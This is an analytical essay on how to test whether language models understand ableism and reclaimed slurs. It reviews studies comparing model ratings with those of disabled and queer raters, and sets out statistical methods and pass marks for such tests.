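| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.75 | 0.509 |

Gemini's scores were much too low, and its average was the furthest off of the four models. But it had the highest rank correlation, meaning it ordered the comments by how bad they were slightly better than the others did. With 175 comments, the gap between 0.509 and 0.362 could partly be luck, so I wouldn't conclude that Gemini was the best at ordering them. Still, the table shows that a model's average can be far off without its ordering being any worse.

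Which measure matters more depends on how the scores will be used. A filter that deletes every comment scored above 6 needs scores at the right level, and Gemini would have let through many comments that disabled people found toxic. A moderator who reads the worst comments first needs only the right order. It's also much easier to correct a model that is consistently two points too low than one that is too high on some comments and too low on others.

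None of these correlations is high, but even a perfect model would not have reached 1. The 130 disabled raters each rated ten comments, so each comment received only six or seven ratings on average, and its average rating depends partly on who happened to see it. The researchers could have estimated the highest achievable correlation by randomly splitting the raters into two halves and comparing the halves' average ratings.

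### Ableism or general hostility?

Cruelty to disabled people is often both ableist and hostile. A model that can detect hostility but has no concept of ableism will therefore get many cases right. Before crediting a model with the concept, we need to know that its ableism scores depend on something other than hostility.

Phutane and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.958 between Claude's toxicity scores and its ableism scores, the highest of the four models. For disabled raters, the correlation was 0.825. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that the two rankings have in common, which is about 92% for Claude and 68% for disabled raters. Claude's ableism scores therefore add very little information to its toxicity scores, as we would expect if both measured general hostility.

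There are other explanations, though. Each of Claude's scores is an average over 20 trials, which removes most of the random variation, while people's averages come from a handful of raters. Random variation lowers correlations. As a rough rule,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of averages, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between comments. If both reliabilities were 0.86 and the true correlation for disabled raters were 0.96, we would observe about 0.83. The whole gap between Claude and the disabled raters could therefore be noise. (Since each person gave both ratings together, their errors probably went in the same direction, which would raise the observed correlation and make this explanation weaker.) The prompt also asked models for a toxicity rating first and an ableism rating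 second, so the first number may have influenced the second.

Claude rated the implicit comments as significantly more ableist than disabled people did. This is harder to reconcile with the hostility explanation, because many of these comments sound polite, and Claude should have rated them as less ableist than disabled people did if it had been measuring only hostility. Claude may have recognised ableism and based its toxicity ratings on that. A correlation between the two judgments can't show which influenced the other.

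One of the 25 non-ableist comments pointed out, in capital letters, that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still affects them. Disabled raters gave the comment 1.33 for ableism, explaining that it described an ableist word and didn't use it as an insult. Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0, seemingly because it contained the slur, or perhaps because of the capital letters. A moderation system that rated comments this way would delete complaints about slurs from the people it was supposed to protect.

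A test can separate the two abilities if it includes all four combinations of tone and content. The comments in the left column below come from the two collections of ableist speech that Phutane and her colleagues used, and the examples on the right are invented.

| | Ableist | Not ableist |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | "ALL PEOPLE WITH DISABILITIES ARE DEFECTIVE" | Swearing at a wheelchair user who pushed into a queue, as one would at anybody |
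| Friendly | "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" | Telling a blind woman that her coat is lovely |

A model that detects only hostility will correctly classify comments that are both hostile and ableist, and comments that are neither, but it will get the other two kinds wrong. If all four kinds are equally common, it scores 50%. The collection contains plenty of ableist comments that aren't hostile, and some models misjudged them. For example, disabled raters gave the fashion compliment 8.40 for toxicity, while Gemini gave it 2.60. But the non-ableist comments were either unrelated to disability or personal accounts, so almost none of them can have been hostile to a disabled person. We therefore don't know whether these models would have called any rudeness to a disabled person ableist.

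### Reclaimed slurs

Slurs that their targets have reclaimed allow a stricter version of the same check, because judgments of the same word change with the speaker. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took tweets by non-binary people that contained a slur used without apparent malice. They replaced the slur with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled each blank with each of eight slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators, recruited through the organisation Queer in AI, judged the resulting posts, with two annotators per post. They decided whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and whether it would be harmful if the author didn't.

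The annotators called 15.5% of posts harmful when they imagined an author from inside the group, and 82.4% when they imagined one from outside. Some of that difference came from their instructions, which listed eleven criteria for harm, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority, and applied nine of them only to outsiders. The annotators may well have agreed with judging outsiders more strictly, but the study can't show how far they would have done so without being told to.

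Three language models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral) judged the same posts, along with two older toxicity classifiers. Dorn and colleagues scored them on precision, which is the share of flagged posts that the annotators also considered harmful, and recall, which is the share of harmful posts that the model flagged. They combined the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On posts by authors inside the group, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.97 but a precision of only 0.18. We can calculate from these figures that it flagged about 80% of the posts that the annotators considered harmless.

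That result is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers hadn't yet told the models who wrote the posts. A model could give each post only one score, but the annotators usually gave different answers depending on whether the author belonged to the group, and no single score could match both. A second prompt stated whether the author belonged to the group, and a third added four worked examples with reasons. On posts by members of the group, GPT-3.5's F1 rose from about 0.30 to 0.39 and then 0.47, and Llama 2 reached 0.53 with the worked examples. So these models could make some use of the author's identity, but not nearly as well as the annotators.

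F1 scores depend heavily on how many posts are harmful, so the language models' much higher scores when the authors were outsiders, up to about 0.8, don't by themselves show better judgment. Most of those posts counted as harmful, so a program that flagged all of them would have scored about 0.90. The same program would have scored about 0.27 when the authors were inside the group.

This also affects one of Dorn and colleagues' most striking conclusions, that models did worst on posts whose wording made clear that the author belonged to the group, such as those calling the group "us". F1 on these posts was never above 0.24. But the recall figures for this set are all multiples of one fifteenth, so apparently only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. With so few, precision is bound to be low unless a model wrongly flags hardly any of the harmless posts. When GPT-3.5 had no other information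 about the author, it wrongly flagged about 59% of the harmless posts in this set, compared with about 80% of harmless posts overall. The clues in the wording seem to have influenced its judgments, but not enough. When it was told outright that the author belonged to the group, it wrongly flagged only about 35%.

The templates, which put different slurs into the same sentence, give better evidence that the models were reacting to words. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments. It explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores when the prompt gave no information about the author, and less as the prompt gave more context. The annotators judged mainly by who was speaking and how they were using the word, while the models gave particular slurs high scores almost regardless of either.

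The study is small, with only two judgments per post, and the researchers dropped 88 items on which one annotator saw definite harm and the other saw none. They also chose tweets that one of the classifiers, Detoxify, had rated highly toxic, so its false alarms were partly a result of how they built the collection. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, reports that Detoxify did better on its examples than on reclaimed slurs. This fits the idea that reclaimed slurs are unusually difficult for classifiers, but we would also expect it if only one collection had been selected for Detoxify's mistakes.

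### Explanations

A model may judge a remark correctly and still explain its judgment badly. Phutane and colleagues asked another 40 disabled people to assess the four models' explanations for 25 of the comments. Some participants saw one explanation at a time and suggested improvements, and others chose between two. Participants had no clear favourite among the models and criticised all four for explanations that were generic, clinical or judgmental.

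Some of these complaints were about tone. When someone prayed for God to take away a person's wheelchair forever, Gemini called the remark "extremely malicious", while a disabled participant thought that people who say such things just don't realise that an injury can be permanent. Many participants wanted explanations that would educate the speaker. That is a good reason to design a chatbot differently, but a person can understand ableism perfectly and be rude about it. (The prompt had also told models that they could be as "candid, blunt, and elaborate" as they liked.)

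Other complaints were about content, which is more relevant to whether a model has the concept. Llama began many explanations by saying that a comment was not ableist but might be condescending. One participant replied that the condescension was itself ableist, whatever the speaker had intended. If most members agree, Llama was wrong about what counts as ableism, and changing its tone would not correct the error.

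The models' vaguer explanations are difficult to assess. When given the comment "You can't have light-sensitive migraines if you're blind", Claude replied that the speaker had assumed disabilities were "mutually exclusive or monolithic". A disabled participant explained that many people who are legally blind have some sight, and that vision isn't the only cause of headaches. Claude's answer isn't wrong, but it doesn't mention eyes, light or migraines, and would apply almost as well to a remark about deaf people who use wheelchairs. An explanation that fits many remarks is weak evidence that the model understood this one, and saying that a comment "perpetuates stigma" is even weaker evidence.

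Length probably contributed to this. GPT-4's explanations averaged 12 words, which leaves little room for specifics, while disabled people's averaged 35. The participants' comments also show that they knew they were reading an AI's work. They didn't do a blind comparison of human and model explanations. If they had, they might have found some of the same coldness in the human ones.

### Which annotations members prefer

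In a blind comparison by Smith and colleagues, disabled people judged an AI's annotations better than those made by other disabled people. The researchers first had 110 disabled people annotate seven short stories, each about a different kind of disability. Participants rated each sentence for ableism and, unless they disagreed that it was ableist, identified the offending words, explained the problem and wrote a correction. They often disagreed with one another about the sentences, as the low kappa scores showed. The researchers combined the responses into one set of annotations per story and had GPT-4o produce another. A second panel of disabled people then judged both sets for the story about their own disability. The researchers told this panel that both sets came from an AI, so that nobody would favour the human version out of loyalty.

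On average, the panel agreed with 72.3% of the identifications, explanations and corrections, with no significant difference between the human and AI versions. The human annotations did slightly better on identification for six of the seven stories, and the AI did better on correction for six of the seven. If there were no real difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. When participants were asked for their overall favourite, 43.9% preferred the AI's annotations, 23.4% preferred the human ones, and 32.7% were undecided.

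These percentages don't fit any of the three sizes that the paper gives for the second panel. They fit a panel of 107, of whom 47 chose the AI, 25 chose the human annotations and 35 chose neither. Those numbers also reproduce the paper's chi-square value of 6.80. Leaving out the 35 who chose neither, a split as uneven as 47 to 25 would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times. So the preference for the AI is probably real, despite the paper's inconsistent panel sizes.

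It's less clear what their preference was based on. GPT-4o had a big advantage because it had also written the stories. One participant, for example, praised its corrections for being as well written as the original text. The researchers also chose GPT-4o's prompts by trial and error, after earlier ones produced inconsistent and overly critical annotations.

The human version combined many people's answers. The first panel had to keep explanations under 300 characters, avoid anecdotes and write in the neutral tone of a spell checker. The researchers kept any phrase that at least two people had flagged for a similar reason, which can let careless flags into the answer key. GPT-4o then drafted summaries of the explanations and corrections, and the researchers edited these by hand to restore participants' own wording, including conflicting views where people disagreed. The panel that judged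 the annotations complained mainly that the human ones were wordy and that their corrections didn't always match the explanations. We would expect these faults in text assembled this way, so we can learn little from them about how well any one participant understood ableism. GPT-4o's part in the human version may also have made the two sets of annotations more alike.

The 72.3% doesn't measure how often GPT-4o's verdicts matched members' own verdicts, either. Participants judged only the sentences that an annotator had flagged, so missing ableism didn't lower an annotator's score. They also read the argument for each flag before saying whether they agreed. One autistic participant saw nothing ableist in the story at first but changed their mind after reading the AI's notes. To test whether GPT-4o has the moral concept, the researchers would have needed to have the second panel judge the sentences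 before seeing any annotations, then count how many of those verdicts GPT-4o matched.

These results seem to conflict with the complaints about cold and condescending explanations because the two groups of participants were reacting to different things. GPT-4 Turbo had explained a stranger's insult in a dozen words, and people wanted warmth. GPT-4o gave detailed notes and corrections for a piece of fiction, and people liked that the notes were clear and easy to use. But Smith and colleagues' participants also found the AI's tone sterile at times, and said the human annotations had more emotional depth and drew more on experience. One deaf participant objected that the AI had removed a mention of deafness that mattered to the story. Someone can reasonably prefer the AI's notes as an editing tool and still think the human ones show a better understanding of ableism.

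### Newer models and other languages

Results like these can go out of date quickly. *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025), by two of the researchers behind the first ableism study, reused 100 of that study's comments (85 ableist and 15 not) with new raters and mostly newer models. The raters, 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, scored comments for ableism from 0 to 10. On the ableist comments, American raters averaged 6.47. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 9.32, almost three points higher, whereas the earlier Gemini had been 1.66 points too low. GPT-4o averaged 8.98 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8.32. On the non-ableist comments, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama now scored slightly below the American raters, although 15 comments are too few to say much about false alarms.

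The scale and the selection of comments changed between the studies, but neither change plausibly explains why Gemini's ratings went from well below disabled raters' to well above them. The first study concluded that Gemini needed adjusting because its ratings were closer to non-disabled people's. A developer who followed that advice by raising the newer model's scores would have moved them further from disabled raters' scores.

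The study also included four models developed in India. One of them, Gajendra, gave the ableist comments almost the same average rating as disabled people in India did (6.98, compared with 6.97), but it rated the non-ableist comments higher (3.91, compared with 2.43). It therefore separated the two kinds of comment much less sharply, by 3.07 points instead of 4.54. Phutane and Vashistha say that Indian models underestimated ableism, but on the English comments this is clearly true of only two of the four, Krutrim and Airavata.

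Disabled people in the two countries explained ableism differently. Indian participants put more weight on the speaker's intent and the relationship between the people involved, and often wanted to educate the speaker. They seldom used the idea of "inspiration porn", the presentation of disabled people as inspiring merely because they are disabled. That idea appears often in American discussions of ableism and in the models' explanations. The paper describes the Indian participants as more tolerant of ableist comments, even though their average ratings were higher than the Americans'. The rank correlation between the two groups' ableism ratings was 0.554. With only three to five ratings per comment, some of that disagreement must be noise, but an answer key from one country clearly can't safely replace one from the other.

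All the models gave lower ratings when the same comments were in Hindi. The researchers had translated the comments by hand and had two other speakers check them, so the lower ratings probably aren't due only to the comments losing force in translation. The models may have been worse at Hindi. The Hindi test still concerned a concept that American disability activists did much to shape, so it doesn't show whether a model can apply a moral term that Hindi speakers use and English speakers don't.

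In *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*, HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. The best cut-off for calling a slur reclaimed varied considerably between languages, so a developer who set it using English tweets would misjudge more Spanish and Italian ones than necessary. CAB-Igbo is closer to what a designer needs for testing an Igbo term for good character, because its questions come from Igbo sources, but it tests knowledge of customs and proverbs more than moral judgment.

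A model that judges other people's remarks well may still treat disabled users badly. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) examined models' own answers to 175 prompts about disability. Four evaluators with experience of disability labelled answers from Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 as harmful or safe. Two of them judged each answer. They labelled nearly 14% of the answers to innocent questions as harmful. For instance, when a blind user asked how to cook an egg, a model advised her to touch the hot pan, which could burn her.

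The evaluators disagreed about 27% of the answers, and their average Cohen's kappa was only 0.31. Agreement was lowest on pity, at 0.09, and highest on physical harm and stereotyping. People can agree that a hot pan is dangerous without sharing any view about ableism, but deciding whether an answer is pitying takes the kind of judgment that a moral concept test is meant to examine. A model's score will therefore depend a good deal on how many of the test's cases involve physical danger and how many involve pity.

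## How much agreement with community members counts as success?

A designer who has scored a model against an answer key still has to decide whether the score is good enough. Researchers often use a scale for agreement coefficients that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On their scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Klaus Krippendorff recommended stricter thresholds for his own coefficient, alpha. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes him as saying that researchers customarily require at least 0.8, and that 0.667 is the lowest acceptable value even for tentative conclusions.

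Both sets of marks are for judging how reliable raters are. In content analysis, for example, trained observers might sort news stories by topic. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, explain that researchers can trust conclusions from such data only after showing that the data are reliable. If alpha is too low, the researchers can rewrite the instructions and retrain the observers. A test designer can't retrain disabled people until they agree about ableism, and a model's score depends on how much they agree.

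If the kappa between two typical members is 0.25, a model that matched their shared key perfectly would have a kappa of about 0.5 with a typical member, which is only "moderate" and below both of Krippendorff's marks. On an easier set of cases, where members agree with one another at 0.95, a model that agreed with them at 0.82 would count as "almost perfect", even though it agreed with them less than they agreed with one another. Landis and Koch called their own divisions arbitrary, and *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

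### The highest score to expect

A better mark starts from how well members agree. If their answers correlate at r with one another, a model that knows the shared key perfectly will correlate at only √r with any one of them, because nobody can predict a member's random errors from the key. Averaging several members' answers cancels some of the errors and so raises the ceiling on a model's score. The Spearman-Brown formula, which helps a designer decide how many members to recruit, also gives the height of this ceiling. A typical member's correlation with the same average is √r times the ceiling. With r = 0.25, the figures are:

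| Number of members averaged | Model that knows the key perfectly | Another typical member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.5 is therefore the highest we could expect against one member's ratings, mediocre against the average of six members' ratings, and about what a typical member would get against the average of thirty. In the first ableism study by Phutane and colleagues, six or seven disabled people rated each comment, and the models' toxicity ratings had rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the averages of those ratings. If the raters correlated at about 0.25 with one another, the models did roughly as well as one more disabled rater would have, and much worse than a model with the correct answers. If the raters agreed more closely, the models did worse than another rater would have.

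This calculation treats every disagreement as an error around a single answer key. If members belong to two camps with different keys, a model that predicts both keys perfectly can still score well below the ceiling against the overall average. This is another reason to score contested items separately, against soft labels.

### Comparing the model with one member at a time

The last column of the table suggests a natural comparison. A designer can leave one member out, measure how well that person agrees with the rest, and see whether the model agrees with the rest equally well. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test of whether researchers may replace human annotators with a model. Applied to members, it works like this:

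1. Leave out one member, say Amina. For each case, calculate what share of the remaining members gave the same answer as Amina, and what share gave the same answer as the model.
2. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as Amina's, and how often hers is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a tolerance, ε, from Amina's rate. If the model's rate is significantly higher than the result, the model "wins" against Amina.
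4. Do the same for every other member, then correct for the number of tests, since some would succeed by luck. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which demands stronger evidence so that no more than 5% of the wins are likely to be false ones.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of members the model beats. The model passes if it is at least 0.5.

Suppose that Amina and the model tie on 80 of 100 cases, she is closer to the other community members on 12, and the model is closer on 8. Ties count for both, so her rate is 0.92 and the model's is 0.88. With a tolerance of 0.1, the model wins only if its shortfall of 0.04 is significantly below 0.1. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the model doesn't win. With a tolerance of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.0003, so it wins.

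Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. One dataset contained experts' judgments of ten qualities of chatbots' support for young queer people. GPT-4o passed overall on this dataset, but the results varied between qualities. All six models passed on sensitivity but failed on the same four other qualities, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the young person's situation. A designer who tests for several abilities should therefore run the comparison separately for each.

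Calderon and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, mainly because replacing an expert saves more money. Savings are relevant to deciding whom to hire, but not to testing whether a model has a moral concept. The difficulty of recruiting disabled people, for example, has no bearing on how well a model understands ableism. For the separate question of whether a model outperforms people, they set the tolerance to zero, and a designer who wants to show that a model has a concept should stay close to that.

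### Can a mediocre model pass?

Calderon and colleagues say that a model is less likely to pass when annotators disagree widely, because the comparisons become noisy. They also warn that a model might pass because the annotators it is compared with are weak. Either can happen, depending on the number of cases.

To see why, take three members who each give the group's answer with probability p on yes/no questions, and a model that gives it with probability q. Leave one member out. If the other two disagree with each other, the result is a tie. If they agree, they are right with probability p² and wrong with probability (1 − p)². Working through the possibilities, the model's expected shortfall is

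(2p − 1)(p − q)

If p is 0.75, members' answers have a kappa of about 0.25, and a coin, for which q is 0.5, has a shortfall of 0.125. With 100 cases and a tolerance of 0.2, the coin will usually fail because the test can't rule out a shortfall above 0.2. With 500 cases, it will usually pass. The test would also score the coin as equal to or better than a member on about 78% of cases, since ties count in the coin's favour.

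When members are equally competent and "yes" and "no" are equally common, coin-flipping's shortfall against three members is half their kappa. Coin-flipping could therefore eventually pass at a tolerance of 0.2 whenever kappa is below 0.4, as all the kappas in Smith and colleagues' first study are.

Recruiting 15 members instead of three helps, because the majority of the other 14 is nearly always right and the coin's shortfall grows to about 0.24. But a model that is right 60% of the time, compared with 75% for a typical member, has a shortfall of about 0.14, so it could still pass at a tolerance of 0.2 with enough cases. With many members, the tolerance is roughly how much less accurate than a typical member a model can be and still pass, so 0.2 allows a gap of about 20 percentage points.

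Calderon and colleagues recommend a tolerance below 0.1 when annotators agree poorly, which would make the coin in the first example fail. A designer can also run the test on a coin and on a program that always says "ableist". If either passes, passing is no evidence that a model has the concept. The second check matters because when most cases have the same answer, a program that always gives that answer will often tie with the annotators. In one of the ten datasets, experts gave the top score 89% of the time for one quality, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always gave the top score would pass. They suggest giving more weight to cases with rarer answers.

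A model also needs to beat only half the members to pass. If 4 of 15 members are deaf, a model could lose to all four and still pass with a winning rate of 11/15. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority verdict does at least as well as every member on every case, so their test is a poor way to tell whether a model understands a minority's view.

### When each member judges only a few cases

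The alternative annotator test requires each member to judge at least 30 cases, and preferably 50 to 100. Phutane and colleagues' raters each judged at most ten. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that the winning rate was uninformative in a study where 288 people each rated only ten pairs of items.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid this problem by testing the group instead of each member. They repeatedly draw a random sample of cases, with three human answers to each, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha. Then they replace one of the three answers with the model's and recalculate alpha. The model passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by no more than a tenth (the default limit) in at least 95% of the samples.

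Models passed in 71 of the 201 combinations tested, which covered 18 models and 20 datasets. Swapping in a model's answers sometimes increased agreement. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45 on a collection of moral judgments about everyday anecdotes.

In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement (alpha) was above 0.1, and they advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A mediocre model can still pass at that level. If alpha is 0.2, the limit allows it to fall to 0.12 when the model's answer replaces one of three members' answers. The replacement affects two of the three pairs, so the model's agreement with a typical member could be as low as 0.08, compared with 0.2 between members. On balanced yes/no questions, a model that is right about 59% of the time could therefore pass in a group whose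 members are right about 72% of the time. A designer testing for a concept should choose a smaller limit, or at least report how poor a model could be and still pass.

### "No significant difference" is not a match

On ableist comments, GPT-4 Turbo's and Llama 3.1's average ratings did not differ significantly from disabled raters'. A small or noisy study may miss a real difference, so this result doesn't establish that the ratings matched. If the lack of a significant difference counted as success, a designer could make a model more likely to pass by recruiting fewer community members.

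Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model agrees with community members. The designer first chooses the largest difference between their ratings that wouldn't matter, say half a point on a ten-point scale. One test then has to rule out that the model's ratings are more than half a point too high, and another that they are more than half a point too low. With each test at the 5% level, this means the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

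Suppose two models both rate remarks 0.2 points higher than members do. Model A was checked against only a few members' ratings, so its confidence interval is wide, from −0.4 to 0.8. Model B's interval runs from 0.1 to 0.3. Model A doesn't differ significantly from members but hasn't been shown to match them. Model B differs significantly, but by too little to matter, so it passes.

An equivalence test of agreement also fails a model that matches the key much better than a typical person does. Calderon and colleagues and Omar and colleagues use one-sided, or "non-inferiority", tests, which accept such a model. Omar and colleagues also tried a two-sided version, which needs far more data. In simulations where the model was exactly as accurate as the people, the model passed the two-sided test only 36% of the time with 200 cases and 52% with 300.

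A one-sided test of agreement is usually better for testing whether a model has a moral concept, since a model that matches the answer key better than most community members do has not failed to grasp the concept. A two-sided test suits average ratings, because a model can be too strict as well as too lenient. It also suits a developer who wants to use a model's answers in place of those of a varied group of disabled people.

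### When more than one answer is defensible

These comparisons usually start from one verdict per member on each case. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which several ratings could be correct. They show that how researchers ask for ratings, combine them and measure agreement can change which model looks best as a judge and what researchers conclude about the systems it judges.

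The scoring method could change the results of a test of ableism. In an invented example, seven of ten community members call each of two remarks ableist and three don't. On the first remark, all ten think either answer is defensible and merely picked the one they slightly preferred. On the second, all ten think only their own answer is defensible. One model goes against the majority only on the first remark, and another only on the second. Scored by majority, each model gets one right. But if we count how many members find each answer acceptable, the first model gets 17 out of 20 (10 + 7) and the second gets 13 (10 + 3).

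The designer can collect this information by asking members for their verdict on each case, then asking whether they would also accept the opposite verdict from someone who understood the concept. The second question adds a few seconds per case. A model should lose few or no points for an answer that nearly everyone accepts, and the pass mark should apply mainly to cases where members think one answer is wrong.

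### What else a pass could require

Even excellent agreement may show little if people outside the community would do just as well. The designer can test this by asking non-disabled people to predict disabled people's verdicts, using the same instructions the model gets. Phutane and colleagues' non-disabled raters gave their own opinions, so their answers would not be a fair baseline. If outsiders predict 84% of verdicts correctly and the model predicts 85%, either the cases require little understanding of ableism or the model adds little to what outsiders already understand.

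Informed outsiders, such as sign-language interpreters or the partners of disabled people, are much harder to beat than ordinary ones. Some of them probably have the concept already, so a model could have it too without beating them. It seems reasonable to require a model to beat ordinary outsiders and at least match informed ones.

Near misses should have their own pass mark, because a model can do well overall by recognising familiar phrases. The mark should be based on how well members do on the same pairs of cases. If a typical member is right about each version 75% of the time, and mistakes on the two versions are independent, that person will get both right in about 56% of pairs. Requiring a model to get both right in 90% of pairs would hold it to a higher standard than its users meet.

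A designer could also require that no subgroup of members fares much worse than the rest. Omar and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which 123 people had judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but only one of them passed in every one of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues also simulated two groups with different views. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated, even if it made fewer errors than people did.

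However, requiring a pass in every group can cause good models to fail. In the simulations, a model that was better than the human raters passed about 88% of the time with 100 cases. If it had that same chance in each of 13 groups, independently, it would pass in all of them only 19% of the time. The designer can avoid this by naming a few important groups in advance and failing a model only if there's good evidence that it serves one of them much worse.

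A model's answers should also stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Omar and colleagues' models passed in 35% of combinations with one standard style of prompt, but in 47% when each model used the style that suited it best. A developer who reports only the best prompt's results is therefore partly reporting luck. Phutane and colleagues varied their prompts over 20 trials and noticed no significant difference, but they then averaged the ratings, which hides whether a model's ratings of particular comments changed. It would be better to fix the prompts in advance and count how often the model's verdict changes. A fair standard for comparison is how often members change their own verdicts when asked twice.

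To test explanations, the designer can mix the model's with members' own, hide who wrote them, and ask other members which they would accept as a good reason. The model's acceptance rate should be close to the members'. The model's explanations need to be about as long as the members', or readers will recognise them because they are shorter.

### The Imitation Game

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use conversation instead of an answer key. In their Imitation Game, an insider puts written questions to two hidden players, a fellow insider and an outsider pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which. The pass rate is the share of games in which the outsider escapes detection, and researchers can compare it across groups.

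Collins and Evans use the game to study what they call interactional expertise, the ability to talk about an activity as its practitioners do without being able to practise it. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a game reported in 2006, nine of these physicists compared his answers to technical questions with a real physicist's. Seven couldn't tell them apart and two picked Collins as the physicist. In other games, blind people were much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. Blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk about what they see, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind.

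A designer could replace the pretender with a language model and have disabled people ask both players about ableism. The questioners could follow up on vague answers, which a fixed list of cases doesn't allow. The blind players' success suggests that a model might learn a concept from a community's talk alone, if enough of that talk is in the training data. That condition seems more likely to hold for ableism than for an Igbo term used mostly in speech.

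*Expertise revisited I* (2016) says that Collins's success in fooling the insiders showed expertise only to the extent that the test was reasonable. The organisers had banned mathematical questions, nobody asked personal ones, and someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. These restrictions make sense for a language model too. Without them, a questioner might identify the model by its perfect spelling, which has nothing to do with ableism, or the model might win by inventing a touching story about using a wheelchair, which would show skill at making things up. The restricted game comes close to testing whether a model can judge and explain cases as members do.

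Whether a model passes would still depend on the questioner, since someone who asks only for a definition of ableism will be easy to fool. The designer therefore needs to know how often ordinary outsiders pass with the same questioners, and a model should do much better. Failure is also hard to interpret, because insiders can misjudge one another. A disabled person who rarely talks about disability, for example, might sound like an impostor.

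Small samples cause the same problem here as in other comparisons. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a version in which people impersonated a particular individual. Questioners identified the real person in 17 of 30 games (57%), which is not distinguishable from guessing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 73%, so they may have been fairly good at it. If the true rate were exactly 50%, researchers would need about 210 games to have an 80% chance of showing that it is within ten points of 50%. Questioners' confidence can't replace more games, because those who guessed wrong were still 72% confident on average, compared with 86% for those who guessed right.

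### Who sets the mark?

Whoever sets the pass mark can decide the result, so it matters that they set it before seeing any scores. Developers benefit from a low mark, and test designers may want a high one to make their test look demanding. Community members suffer much of the harm from a model's mistakes, so they have the best claim to say how bad each kind of mistake is. The designer can then turn their answers into numbers.

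Suppose a platform receives 1,000 comments, 100 of them ableist. Filter A misses 10 of the ableist comments and wrongly deletes 81 harmless ones. Filter B misses 30 and wrongly deletes 18. The table shows each filter's total mistakes, weighted by seriousness, with each mistake of the less serious kind counted as 1.

| | Filter A | Filter B | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally bad | 91 | 48 | 100 |
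| A missed comment is five times as bad | 131 | 168 | 500 |
| A wrongful deletion is ten times as bad | 820 | 210 | 100 |

Filter A is best if members think a missed comment is at least about three times as bad as a wrongful deletion. If they are much more worried about losing their own posts, as people who use reclaimed words may be, neither filter should pass. Members will disagree about how bad each error is, so the designer could ask a range of them how the two compare and pass a filter only if it is better than no filter at every ratio that a substantial number of them propose.

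The consequences of mistakes should affect decisions about using a model, but they can't change whether it has the concept. More mistakes are acceptable in a writing assistant that only suggests changes than in a filter that deletes people's posts, even if the same model runs both. High stakes do justify demanding stronger evidence before anyone relies on the claim. Calderon and colleagues let the tolerance depend on both the consequences of mistakes and the cost of human annotators. In a test with community members, these considerations often conflict, because members' time is scarce and mistakes about them can do real harm. The harm should count for more, so the tolerance should be smaller.

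### A scorecard for an invented model

The model and results below are invented. Thirty disabled people judged 200 cases for ableism, including 40 pairs of near misses, after the designer had set aside the contested items. Their answers correlated with one another at 0.25. The model matched the answer key on 170 cases, or 85%, compared with 75% for a typical member. Members agreed on the pass marks before the designer ran the model.

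| Criterion | Mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with members' average answer | Above a typical member's 0.48 (ceiling 0.95) | 0.67 | Pass |
| Leave-one-out comparison, tolerance 0.05 | Beats at least half of members | Beats 22 of 30 | Pass |
| Comparison with informed outsiders' majority prediction | Significantly better | Only the model right on 31 cases, only the outsiders right on 14 | Pass |
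| Both versions of a near miss right | At least the typical member's 22 of 40 pairs | 12 of 40 | Fail |
| Cases about deafness, judged by a separate panel of 30 deaf people | At least 24 of 30 | 16 of 30 | Fail |
| Same verdict after rewording | At least members' 90% when asked twice | 92% | Pass |
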